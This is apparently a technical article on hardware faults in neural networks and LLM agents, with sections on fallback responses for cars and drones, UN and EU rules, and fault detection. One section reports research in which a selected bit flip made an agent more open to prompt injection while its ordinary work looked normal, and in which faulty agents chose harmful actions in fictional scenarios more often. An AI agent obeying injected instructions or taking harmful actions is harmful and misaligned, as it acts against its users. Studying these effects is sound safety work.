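With eight faults per run, 85.6% of runs went wrong. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of spoiling the run, we would expect 1 − 0.783^8, or 86%. Meta's measurements on a recommendation model fit the same formula. One flip in the layers nearest the output spoiled 0.4% of results, and 128 flips spoiled 40%, as expected if faults act independently. It therefore seems safe to estimate the effect of several scattered faults from single-fault tests.

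#### Which layers are weakest

The studies differ on which parts of a language model need the most protection. Huang and colleagues found the last three or four blocks of layers most sensitive, because few calculations remain after them to dampen an error. Within the last block, the weakest part was the down-projection, a step that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. Faults there cut accuracy on the yes-or-no questions by seven to ten points. But in the largest Llama model that Chai and colleagues tested, the first layer was the most vulnerable. In all six of their models, the weakest component was the output layer, which turns the final numbers into a score for each possible token.

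Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) got a third result in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*. The attention layers and the large layers between them failed sooner than the output layer. But the researchers flipped a fixed share of all bits, so components with more weights received more flips, and the large layers hold over 60% of the weights in the models they examined. Their ranking is useful for predicting where random memory errors will do the most total damage, but not for finding which single weight is most sensitive.

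A designer who can protect only part of a model should measure how faults affect that model's output, using the number format and software it will run with in service. Published rankings are good for deciding what to test first.

#### Broken or merely wrong

Wen and colleagues also sorted the corrupted answers into four types: meaningless tokens, a drift from one language into another, fluent text with faulty logic, and answers that stopped too early. At low error rates, most corrupted answers were fluent but illogical. At high rates, the output became meaningless tokens. In programming tasks, this change happened abruptly once more than about one bit in a billion was wrong.

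At a rate of one in a billion, a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, or 112 billion bits, would have over 100 flips at once. At the lowest rate in the study, one in a trillion, about nine runs in ten would have no flips at all, so some of the faulty logic at that rate may be the model's own mistakes. The overall pattern is still plausible. The mildest faults are both the most likely and the hardest to see, which is a problem for anyone who relies on checking whether the text looks normal.

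### Faults in language-model agents

An agent uses a language model repeatedly. At each step, the agent chooses an action, such as a call to an external tool, receives the result and decides what to do next. It may notice an earlier mistake along the way, or it may act on that mistake.

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks. About 2,400 runs had no fault and about 4,300 had one. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one random weight and left them flipped until the run ended. The tools and the rest of the software worked normally. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, with two others for comparison.

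The experiments used two-bit faults because common forms of ECC can't correct them. ECC like the A100's would still detect most of these faults and stop the program, so the results apply mainly to memory with weaker ECC or none, and to errors that ECC misses.

On HomeBench, a test in which the model controls devices in a smart home, the share of fully correct results fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. The average number of output tokens rose by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505. Most of this increase came from a few runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached its limit. Across all the tests, such runs accounted for 96% of the extra tokens. Monitoring for a sudden rise in output length may therefore be a simple way to detect faults, though it would catch only those that are already easy to see.

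Agents had time to correct themselves only in AgentDojo, a test with several rounds of tool use. They never recovered from endless repetition. After a malformed tool call, the main model completed the task in 24.4% of cases. Sometimes the agent noticed that nothing had changed and tried again, and sometimes it checked its call against the tool's specification and corrected the format.

The other newer Qwen model recovered about as often, but IBM's Granite 4.1 did so in only 3.3% of cases. Malformed calls were far more common with the newer Qwen model than with the others. It's unclear how many of these the faults caused, because Rubey and colleagues give no figure for malformed calls in healthy runs.

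In some faulty runs, the agent wrote fluently, without repetition, and called its tools in the correct format, but it misread a number, made an unjustified change to a transaction or sent a report to the wrong person. A format check would have passed all of these runs. Rubey and colleagues give examples of these errors, which are the most worrying kind, but do not report how often they occurred.

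#### Effects on security and alignment

AgentDojo also measures resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. On average, random faults barely changed how often these attacks succeeded. With the main model, they succeeded in 32.7% of healthy runs and 32.5% of faulty runs. The success rate rose slightly in one of the other two models and fell slightly in the other.

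The researchers then took one random fault after which an attack had succeeded and ran the whole test with it in place. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43%. In the part of the test that imitates the office messaging service Slack, it rose from 57% to 92%. The model's performance on ordinary tasks didn't suffer (it went from 56% to 58%), so someone who monitored only the quality of the agent's work wouldn't have noticed a problem.

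The researchers picked this fault for its bad result, so it can't be used to estimate how common such faults are. It does prove that they exist and that an average near zero can hide them.

A third test put the agents in fictional situations where they could choose a harmful action to reach their goal. The main model did so in 33.3% of runs without faults and 42.2% with them. The rates for the other two models fell slightly with faults, from 5.6% each to 3.4% and 4.5%. All the fault-free rates are multiples of one-eighteenth, which suggests a small sample, and Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics to separate the effect of faults from ordinary variation. There is not yet good reason to believe that random faults make models in general more or less likely to behave harmfully.

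### Random and selected faults in a driving system

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, injected faults into openpilot, open-source software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. The software controlled a simulated car that started 50 metres behind another vehicle at 35 mph. In the four scenarios, the road curved, the vehicle in front slowed down or stopped, or another car cut in.

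The researchers flipped two bits in the weights of openpilot's neural network, and the network used the corrupted weights for every later camera frame. Random flips still caused no collisions. The car left its lane in 1% of runs, the same rate as without a fault.

Next, the researchers searched for the bit flips that would distort the predicted path most, and triggered them at risky moments. Forward collisions occurred in 24.5% of the 400 runs and side collisions in 61%. When they triggered the same kind of flips at random moments, the figures were 21.5% and 59%, so the choice of bits mattered much more than the timing. The search also found dangerous flips in a newer version of openpilot, where 27.5% of runs ended in a forward collision.

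The comparison is a little unfair, because the random trials flipped only sign bits, while the search could also flip exponent bits. Random flips of the top exponent bit might have caused some collisions. But with more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, a random test could easily miss the few pairs that make the car swerve.

### How much a clean series proves

Suppose an engineer injects *n* random faults and sees no harmful result. If the true probability of harm per fault is *p*, the chance of such a clean series is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

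(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the upper limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean runs, the engineer can only say that fewer than 1% of such faults cause harm. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million clean runs. If there were also 400 random driving trials, the absence of collisions means that fewer than 0.75% of random sign-bit faults cause a collision in those four scenarios.

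The limit can be much weaker for the faults that matter most. Out of 300 random flips in bfloat16 weights, only about 19 will hit the top exponent bit. Even if none of those 19 does harm, up to 15% of flips in that bit could still be harmful. It's better to test this dangerous group separately, with several hundred flips, and then weight the result by the bit's share of all flips. Chai and colleagues did something similar, making 500 runs for each bit position they examined.

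The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. With randomness off, repeating one fault on one input 300 times gives the same result every time, so it counts as one test. Consecutive frames from one drive are only slightly more independent. A limit for random faults does not apply to an attacker, who can search for harmful flips as Zhao and colleagues did.

### What software injection misses about real defects

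Software injection takes little computation because it changes numbers in a normally working program, but the researcher has to guess which wrong numbers a defective chip would produce. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the usual guesses against a simulation of a data-centre GPU's circuits, down to individual logic gates. In each run, the team, mostly from Nvidia, fixed one signal permanently at 0 or 1, as a manufacturing defect or wear might do, and compared the program's output with that of a healthy chip. The simulations took over three million hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption.

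The wrong numbers were quite different from random single-bit flips:

- About half were zeros, mostly because a defect in the control circuits had kept a calculation from taking place.
- Only 1% were infinities or invalid numbers, so a program that looks for these would miss nearly all the corrupted values.
- Of the other wrong values, fewer than 40% differed from the correct number in a single bit.
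- Exponent bits changed less often than fraction bits.
- Errors came in regular patterns, such as every eighth or sixteenth value, and a defect in the control circuits often spoiled 20–75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks.

Compared with the error patterns Tung and colleagues measured, random single-bit injection produces too many enormous numbers and too few widespread errors. It's hard to tell whether this makes a model look more fragile or more robust than it is. Tung and colleagues propose a software tool that would draw its errors from the measured patterns, but they don't report how those patterns affect a complete language model.

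Their simulation covered only permanent defects in a reduced GPU with two processor blocks, and the programs were short tests of single operations. The output memory initially contained zeros, so a calculation that never ran left a zero. In a running service, the same defect might leave an old number from an earlier request, which would look much more plausible.

Whether a real defect causes an error also depends on the data, as the faulty GPU at ByteDance showed. Software injection applies the fault regardless of the data, so it can measure the damage from an error but not how often a defective chip would make one. The formula for several independent faults doesn't apply to a defective chip, because the chip tends to repeat the same error in the same kind of calculation.

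Operators can fill part of this gap with defective GPUs they have removed from service. They can run the real model on a defective GPU and a healthy one with the same inputs and compare the outputs, without having to guess how the fault behaves. The sample will be small and limited to defects already found, but it can show whether the injected errors were at all realistic.

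## Deciding what the system must do when the platform fails

Designers can use failure rates and injection tests to learn which failures matter, but they then have to decide what the system should do when one happens. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) makes this decision part of the "safe operating concept", a description of how an autonomous system stays safe both in normal operation and after failures such as a lost communication link. Designers should make this decision before choosing hardware, because it determines how quickly the system must detect a failure and what has to keep working afterwards.

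### A procedure for choosing the response

The right response depends on both the failure and the situation. A GPU crash is a minor problem in a parked car but an emergency in the middle lane of a motorway. The designer therefore goes through five steps for every combination of failure and operating situation.

1. **Is stopping safe here?** The answer has to hold until somebody deals with the problem. A quiet side street will do even if that takes an hour.
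2. **Can a person take over in time?** The person has to notice the warning, understand the situation and act, and needs controls that still work.
3. **Which function has to continue, and for how long?** This is usually much less than the full service. A car leaving a motorway has to steer, brake and see what is around it, but it no longer needs to find its destination.
4. **Does the response fit into the available time?**
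5. **What happens if the response fails too?** The chain of fallbacks should end in a state that needs no more computing, such as a parking brake that holds without electric power.

Twenty failures and 15 situations make 300 pairs. Grouping the failures by what the receiver gets (no output, late output, a wrong value with an alarm, or a wrong value without one) reduces these to 60. The system can't respond to a wrong value that comes without an alarm until some check detects it.

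### The same failure in three systems

Suppose the processor that runs the neural network crashes, and a monitor notices at once.

| | Diagnostic image classifier | Car on a motorway | Drone or aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is stopping safe? | Yes, if a clinician reads the image soon enough | Usually only outside the traffic lanes | There is no stopped state in flight |
| Can a person take over? | Usually, within minutes or hours | Only if someone in the car is ready to drive | Only with a pilot and, for a drone, a working radio link |
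| What must continue? | Delivery of the original image | Steering, braking and a view of nearby traffic | Stable flight and a way to reach a landing place |
| Suitable response | Withhold the result and tell the clinician | Leave the lane, then stop | Continue on a backup, then land |

One of the Safety Critical Systems Club's standard examples is a classifier that labels medical images benign or malignant. Withholding the label works well here because the clinician still has the image. The main danger is that a missing result looks like a benign one. If the screen normally shows a red mark on suspicious scans, a scan without a mark seems healthy, so the software has to display "not analysed" explicitly. The same problem arises when the software sorts the queue by urgency, so it must not move scans without a result to the bottom.

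Withholding is also safe only if the hospital has enough clinicians to do the work. If the classifier normally clears 300 of 400 scans a day without a human reader, a day-long outage leaves 300 scans that nobody has planned time to read.

If a car's computing platform fails on a motorway, the backup has to keep driving until the car can stop safely. At 120 km/h, two lane changes of five seconds each take the car 333 metres. Braking gently at 2 m/s² on the hard shoulder takes another 17 seconds and 278 metres. The car needs steering, brakes and some perception for about 27 seconds and 600 metres after the failure. If there is no hard shoulder and the next exit is three kilometres away, it needs them for more than two minutes at 80 km/h.

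An aircraft may need its backup for the rest of the flight. Even when a small four-rotor drone hovers in place, it uses up its battery and depends on a controller that constantly adjusts the motors. If that controller fails at 50 metres, the drone hits the ground about three seconds later. Losing a neural network that only detects obstacles is much less serious, provided a separate conventional controller keeps the drone stable. The drone can then hold its position briefly and descend to a landing place checked before the flight.

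### Comparing the responses

| Response | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | Simple, and no wrong value gets through | The receiver mistakes silence for "nothing found", or needs the output to stay in control |
| Reuse the last good value | Bridges a short gap without any interruption | The surroundings change, or the stored value was already wrong |
| Use another source | The information is up to date | The other source depends on the same failed part, or measures less than the receiver assumes |
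| Degrade | Service continues with a larger safety margin | The reduced mode creates a new risk |
| Hand over to a person | People can deal with situations the designers never considered | The person is distracted, absent or badly informed |
| Seek a minimal risk condition | The vehicle no longer needs the failed function | Getting there takes working parts, and the stopping place may be dangerous |
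| Continue on a backup | The user may notice nothing | The same cause disables the backup, or a second failure finds no reserve left |

Designers usually combine several of these responses. A car might reuse its last list of detected objects for a fraction of a second, switch to radar, slow down and then head for the hard shoulder.

Reusing old values is reasonable for very short gaps. If a camera running at 30 frames a second loses one frame, a car at 120 km/h travels an extra 1.1 metres before the next frame. The software can reduce the error by estimating each object's new position from its last known speed. But if a check takes 100 milliseconds to detect a fault, the three most recent results may already be wrong, and the system has to go back to a result from before that period. Every stored value therefore needs a time stamp and an expiry time.

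Another source may not provide the same information. Radar can replace a camera for measuring the distance to the car in front, but it can't detect whether a traffic light is red. The planning software needs a signal that this information is missing, or it may treat "no red light reported" as permission to go.

HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) recommends handling degraded modes with a minimum equipment list, which names the subsystems that must be free of faults in each operating mode. A shuttle's normal mode might require cameras, radar, the GPU and localisation. A second mode might require only radar and localisation, but limit the shuttle to walking pace and ban it from crossing junctions. When a subsystem fails, the software looks for a mode whose required subsystems all still work. If it finds none, the shuttle stops.

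Slowing down is an effective form of degradation because halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. On a motorway, though, a car at walking pace endangers the traffic behind it, so the lowest speed that the remaining sensors can handle isn't always the safest.

#### Handing over to a person

An automated car can hand control to a passenger only if it has enough working hardware to keep driving until the passenger takes over. If the passenger needs five seconds to look up, understand the traffic and grip the wheel, a car at 120 km/h travels 167 metres in that time. A handover therefore won't work if the car suddenly loses its only driving computer, even though handovers are attractive because they seem to make a second computer unnecessary.

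McDermid and colleagues warn that handing control back to a human can be unworkable or even unethical. The ethical problem seems clearest when a designer makes a person responsible for a situation that nobody could resolve in the time left. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, also cautions against underestimating the demands on people expected to supervise automated driving systems.

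#### Continuing on a backup

A backup is safest when the system uses it briefly. Suppose a backup computer fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it fails during a 30-second drive to the hard shoulder is about one in 1.2 million. Over another hour of normal travel, the chance is one in 10,000, or 120 times as high. The designer should limit how long the car may drive without a reserve, even though the passengers would probably prefer to finish the trip, and the car has to report that it has lost its reserve.

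How readily the system should use a response also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A hospital can withhold a result on weak suspicion, since a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of a clinician's time, but a false alarm that stops a car on a motorway could cause the accident the check was meant to prevent.

### How much time the system has

The fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault until it can cause harm if nothing is done. Within that interval, the system must detect the fault, switch to a fallback, and use the fallback to make the situation safe.

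Consider a car whose perception fails while it is moving at a constant speed *v*. A monitor detects the failure after 100 milliseconds, and switching to an emergency controller takes another 200 milliseconds. The controller then brakes at a constant deceleration *a*. The stopping distance is

distance = *v* × (detection time + switching time) + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 50 km/h, *v* is 13.9 metres per second. The car travels 13.9 × 0.3 = 4.2 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s² adds 13.9²/8, or 24 metres. The table also gives the results for 120 km/h and for a case in which the system first reuses an old output for one second.

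| | 50 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (100 ms) | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| Switching (200 ms) | 2.8 m | 6.7 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 24.1 m | 138.9 m |
| Total | 28.3 m | 148.9 m |
| Old output reused for 1 s | 13.9 m more | 33.3 m more |
| Total with the old output | 42.2 m | 182.2 m |

The calculation assumes that the brakes reach full deceleration immediately and that the road has enough grip. A car can brake harder than 4 m/s² on a dry road, but that raises the risk of being hit from behind. A proposed amendment to the UN's rules for automated driving, which the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs summarised in May 2026, also lists 4 m/s² next to fallback in one of its tables.

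Now suppose that perception fails at 50 km/h with a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead. If the car doesn't brake, it hits the lorry after 2.9 seconds, so this is the fault-tolerant time interval. The car needs 24.1 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within the first 15.9 metres, or 1.1 seconds. The monitor and the switch therefore have 1.1 seconds to act, not 2.9. Detection and switching take 0.3 seconds, which leaves a margin of about 0.8 seconds.

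At 120 km/h, with the lorry 150 metres ahead, the car would hit it in 4.5 seconds without braking. To stop in time, the car must start braking within 0.33 seconds, which leaves a margin of only 0.03 seconds if detection takes 100 milliseconds. If detection takes 200 milliseconds, the car hits the lorry at about 15 km/h. A computer that is fast enough for city streets can therefore be too slow for a motorway.

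Following an old output does far more damage. Suppose the obstacle is exactly one normal stopping distance away, so the car could just stop in time. If the car follows its old output for one second before braking, it hits the obstacle at 38 km/h in the city and 59 km/h on the motorway.

Old steering commands are also dangerous. If a car enters a bend with a radius of 750 metres at 120 km/h and keeps steering straight ahead for one second, it drifts sideways by *v*²*t*²/(2*r*) = 33.3²/1,500 = 0.74 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.8 metres on each side. The designer can use such numbers to decide how far the car may travel on old information, then divide that distance by the car's speed to get an expiry time. If the limit is five metres, a value expires after 360 milliseconds at 50 km/h and after 150 milliseconds at 120 km/h.

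These intervals depend on the particular hazard, not on the computer. The classifier's interval may be hours for a routine screening image and minutes for a suspected stroke. For the drone's flight controller, it may be a fraction of a second.

### What the UN rules require

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security software supplier AUTOCRYPT, explains that countries applying UN Regulation No. 185 recognise one another's vehicle approvals, while countries applying the Global Technical Regulation write its requirements into their own law. The forum's adoption therefore doesn't make the technical regulation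 binding everywhere. The American road-safety agency NHTSA said in a January 2026 notice on the draft that a country can conclude, after its national process, that it cannot adopt the text.

The rules distinguish between driving features that rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over on request, and features that don't. AUTOCRYPT reports that if a feature needs a fallback user and nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's current term for a minimal risk condition. The system must also verify that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control.

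Much of the detail on failures is in draft guidance, which the responsible UN working party was due to consider in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a passage in which "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" cover any failure in the system's ability to drive, including faults inside the automated driving system itself. A failed computing platform therefore counts.

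According to another passage, the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. GlobalAutoRegs's summary says the vehicle should end fully stopped with the parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. An August 2026 revision, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers report failures that compromise driving, including lost redundancy and reduced computing capability.

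So the rules leave the choice of response largely to the manufacturer, who has to justify it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said during the negotiations that the two drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It would need evidence such as the five-step procedure and the time calculations above.

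Some points on human takeover are still open. GlobalAutoRegs lists a clarification that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed on 1 October 2026. Under the proposal, a vehicle that needs no fallback user should begin switching off its automated driving at a person's request only if it judges that the person is available to drive.

### What the European Union requires

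EU vehicle law can be more specific where the operating conditions are narrow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must go directly to its minimal risk condition when it recognises misuse or damage to itself. This requirement is easier to justify in a car park than on a motorway because a car at 30 km/h stops in about 11 metres, assuming the 0.3-second delay and 4 m/s² braking used above.

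The same regulation guards against overreaction. If a temporary location error makes the car appear to be outside its permitted area, the car may continue as soon as it has confirmed that it is still inside.

The EU AI Act is much more general. Under Article 15(4), high-risk AI systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, and their providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, redundancy may be a way to achieve robustness and may include backup or fail-safe plans, but a second computer isn't compulsory.

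*Recital 75*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur. Withholding a classifier's result fits this description well. Interrupting operation would not be enough for an aircraft or a car on a motorway, so the designer would have to rely on the article's broader demand for resilience.

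Article 15(4) also sets no maximum detection time or failure rate, so the provider of a high-risk diagnostic classifier will still have to work out its own limits for each failure once the high-risk duties take effect. The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out.

### Is stopping in the lane acceptable?

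People disagree about whether a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition, partly because they disagree about the definition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, first described it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. Five months later, BSI changed the definition to a "stable, stopped condition" that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash. A car stopped in the fast lane can meet the second definition but not the first if its backup could have driven it to the hard shoulder.

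The case for letting a car stop in its lane is that sometimes it can do nothing better. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) says parking outside the lane is preferable, but lists situations in which this is impossible. After a power failure, for example, a car in stop-and-go traffic may exhaust its reserve battery before reaching the side of the road. If several redundant sensors contradict one another, changing lanes could be more dangerous than stopping. A rule against ever stopping in the lane might push manufacturers to build cars that keep moving when they can no longer sense their surroundings properly.

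The consortium is inconsistent about whether a car that stops in its lane after a platform failure has achieved a minimal risk condition. It first says that if the computers can no longer drive at all, the stop is a "failure mitigation strategy" and the car has not achieved one. But its summary calls for accepting a stop in the lane as a valid minimal risk condition in every situation it lists, including several it had just classified as failure mitigation. The earlier distinction is more useful because it separates a car that selected the best available stopping place from one that could no longer select any.

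The argument against stopping in the lane is that a stationary car transfers the risk to other people. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, 167 of them approach the stopped car in ten minutes, and every driver has to notice it in time. The car may also block an ambulance. When one cause stops many cars at once, as happened to robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan, they can block a whole district.

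Critics can also argue that the UN rules give manufacturers only a weak incentive to make vehicles stop in safe places. SAE, the engineering society that publishes the standard definitions of driving automation, noted in April 2026 that the text doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the text also doesn't define an unsafe place. A manufacturer's cars could therefore regularly stop in live lanes without those stops appearing in its reports.

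In a separate proposal that month, also on GlobalAutoRegs, SAE argued that after a feature leaves the conditions it was designed for, it must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user. This would require more than just stopping. But the proposal only covers leaving those conditions, so it doesn't directly settle what a car must do when its computer fails on a road where it is allowed to drive.

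Much of the dispute comes from judging two decisions at once. At the moment of failure, stopping in the lane can be the right choice, because the alternative may be to drive on blind. Selling a car that has no better option after a single computer crash is harder to defend, at least for motorways, because the designer knew such a crash could happen and could have added a backup or kept the car on slower roads.

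A fair standard would accept a stop in the lane as the last fallback, require evidence that single failures seldom lead to one, and count every such stop. The consortium's minimum also seems right. It requires the car to be able to make a controlled stop at any time, with enough reserve power to do so from its top speed, and to stay stationary afterwards even if the power fails.

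## Detecting a platform failure in time

A planned response is only useful if a check triggers it early enough. In the motorway example, the car had a third of a second to notice that its perception had failed and switch to its emergency controller. Detection coverage is the share of relevant faults that the checks catch in time. No single check covers every kind of fault, so designers combine several, starting with those that use the fewest resources.

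| Check | Catches | Misses | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat or watchdog timer | Crashes and hangs | Wrong values | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Deadline check | Late or outdated output | Wrong values that arrive on time | When the deadline passes |
| Error-correcting code (ECC) | Small errors in stored data | Calculation errors, larger memory errors | At the next read |
| Two processors in lockstep | Most hardware errors in either processor | Software bugs, wrong inputs, faults that hit both | Microseconds |
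| Self-test | Permanent defects that the test exercises | Transient faults, many data-dependent defects | At the next test, which may be weeks away |
| Value-range limit | Huge or invalid numbers | Zeros and plausible wrong numbers | Milliseconds |
| Test input with a known answer | Damaged weights, wrong software versions, frequent errors | Rare errors, errors that need other inputs | At the next test |
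| Repeated computation | Most calculation errors | Errors that occur both times | After the repeat |

### Missing and late output

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. A watchdog timer is a separate hardware counter that resets the computer unless the software restarts the count in time. Both test only the part of the program that sends the signal. If that part runs independently of the neural network, the heartbeats can continue after the network has stopped. It is better to send a heartbeat only when the program has finished processing a camera frame, and to include the frame's number.

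Waiting for several missed heartbeats before raising an alarm adds little delay and prevents most false alarms. Suppose a computer sends 100 heartbeats a second, and one in 1,000 is late for harmless reasons. An alarm set to go off after one missed heartbeat would give a false alarm about every ten seconds. An alarm set to go off after three in a row would give one about every 116 days, and would take only 20 milliseconds longer to report a real crash. The gain is smaller in practice, because an overloaded computer tends to be late several times in a row.

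Training systems can wait much longer. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the health of machines every few seconds but tolerates a couple of network alerts within five minutes, because links often recover. When a job hangs, the communication software may take 30 or 60 minutes to report it, so the system raises its own alarm after ten minutes without network traffic. It then compares what all the processes were doing and removes the group of machines that differs from the majority. In one large job, such a group had eight machines, of which typically only one or two were faulty. A data centre can replace the healthy machines it removes because it has spares, which a car lacks.

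A deadline check measures a result's age from the time the camera took the image. The receiver rejects any result that is too old, even if messages still arrive on schedule. This catches overload, gray failures and old images that the system keeps resending. If the camera freezes but keeps adding new time stamps, the software can compare successive images instead, because sensor noise makes two identical frames from a working camera very unlikely.

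Slowness can occasionally reveal wrong values as well. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. One of them got every 64-bit matrix multiplication wrong and took 50 times as long as a healthy GPU, so a time limit would have caught it without any check of the results.

### Errors inside the hardware

ECC checks data whenever the processor reads it, so it acts almost immediately. But Altenbernd and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover errors that arise during a calculation. On the defective ByteDance GPUs, the number of ECC errors was unrelated to the corrupted results, and temperatures and clock speeds also looked normal. An empty error log is therefore poor evidence that a GPU calculates correctly.

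In lockstep, two processor cores execute the same instructions, often a few clock cycles apart, and a comparator checks their outputs continuously. The time offset makes it less likely that one electrical disturbance will cause the same error in both cores. When the outputs differ, the comparator can't identify the faulty core, so the system usually stops or resets. Lockstep is common in small automotive controllers but impractical for a large GPU, because it requires twice the hardware and the GPU's many parallel tasks don't run in exactly the same order each time. A designer can still use a lockstep controller to check the commands the GPU sends to the brakes.

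Self-tests feed prepared patterns into a chip and compare the results with the expected ones. Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *Special Session*, calculate that even a test covering 99% of possible faults misses about 200,000 in a chip with 20 million logic gates. In their simulation of a floating-point unit, the standard test patterns found 98.6% of the faults that fix a signal at 0 or 1, but only 94.9% of those that make a signal too slow. Adding ordinary calculations with random inputs raised these figures to 99.4% and 96.1%. Slow signals are a particular concern because other studies, cited by Angione and colleagues, have linked them to silent data corruption.

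The test also has to use the same number formats as the model. Zheng and colleagues tried several formats on four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in both 16-bit formats, but each made errors in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. All four would therefore have passed a stress test that multiplied only 16-bit matrices.

How fast a self-test finds a defect depends mostly on how often it runs. Meta runs one set of tests during maintenance, which takes 45 to 60 days to reach every server. Another set runs alongside normal work in slices lasting milliseconds to seconds and covers all servers within days. A car could run a longer test whenever it starts and short ones while driving. But passing a test once is weak evidence that the hardware is sound. Lei and colleagues report that a GPU with a known memory fault passed every offline test after a reboot,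 then corrupted data again a month later.

### Checks on the model's calculations

A value-range limit compares numbers inside the network with the largest ones seen in normal operation. It can stop a flipped exponent bit from spreading an enormous number through the model. In the training experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues, such flips raised some attention scores to between 3,000 and 3 × 10^20.

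Many hardware errors produce values within the limits, like the zeros that made up about half the wrong values in the Nvidia-led circuit simulation. On one faulty GPU at ByteDance, Lei and colleagues repeated a matrix multiplication 920,000 times. One result should have been −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU sometimes returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. A limit wide enough for the correct value would reliably catch only infinity.

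A range limit can also give a false alarm when the input is unusual. In heavy snow, for example, a false alarm could make a car lose its perception when that is especially dangerous. Meta describes a more precise version that records the usual distribution of each neuron's outputs. This takes a lot of computation, so the system may check only a sample of requests.

A test input with a known answer checks the whole path from input to output. The system runs a stored image or prompt and compares the result with one from a healthy platform. The two should match bit for bit if the order of calculation is fixed and randomness is off. Wan and colleagues use a similar test when a training job produces invalid numbers, in which every machine runs one training step of a small reference model with fixed weights and data.

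If a defective chip corrupts 1% of runs, finding it with 95% probability takes about 300 tests, or five minutes at one test per second. The rarest defect that Zheng and colleagues observed corrupted only one run in 100 million, even with the data that had first triggered it. Finding it at the same pace would take more than nine years. Varying the test inputs helps with defects that depend on the data, but known-answer tests remain much better at finding frequent errors than rare ones.

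Repeating the real calculation avoids having to choose test data, and a repeat on a second chip can also expose a permanent defect. Repeating everything takes up to twice the computation, so researchers have looked for the parts that matter most. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors in queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens a language model attends to, did the most lasting damage to training but were hard to see in later values. Their method calculates queries and keys twice, checks magnitudes elsewhere in the forward pass and rescales the gradients, the numbers used to adjust the weights. Together, these measures slowed training by 1.65–6.76%. They designed the repeat for transient faults, so it may miss a permanent defect.

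### The matrix checksum

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and there is a way to check a multiplication without repeating all of it. Take these two matrices:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  and  B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

Their product is

AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The rows of AB add up to 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93. The same sums can be calculated without AB. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these two numbers gives

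1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

Now suppose a fault flips one bit and changes the entry 22 to 86. The first row of the product then adds up to 105 instead of 41, so the check finds an error of 64 in that row. The columns add up to 62 and 136 instead of 62 and 72, so the error must be in the first row and second column. Subtracting 64 from that entry restores the correct value.

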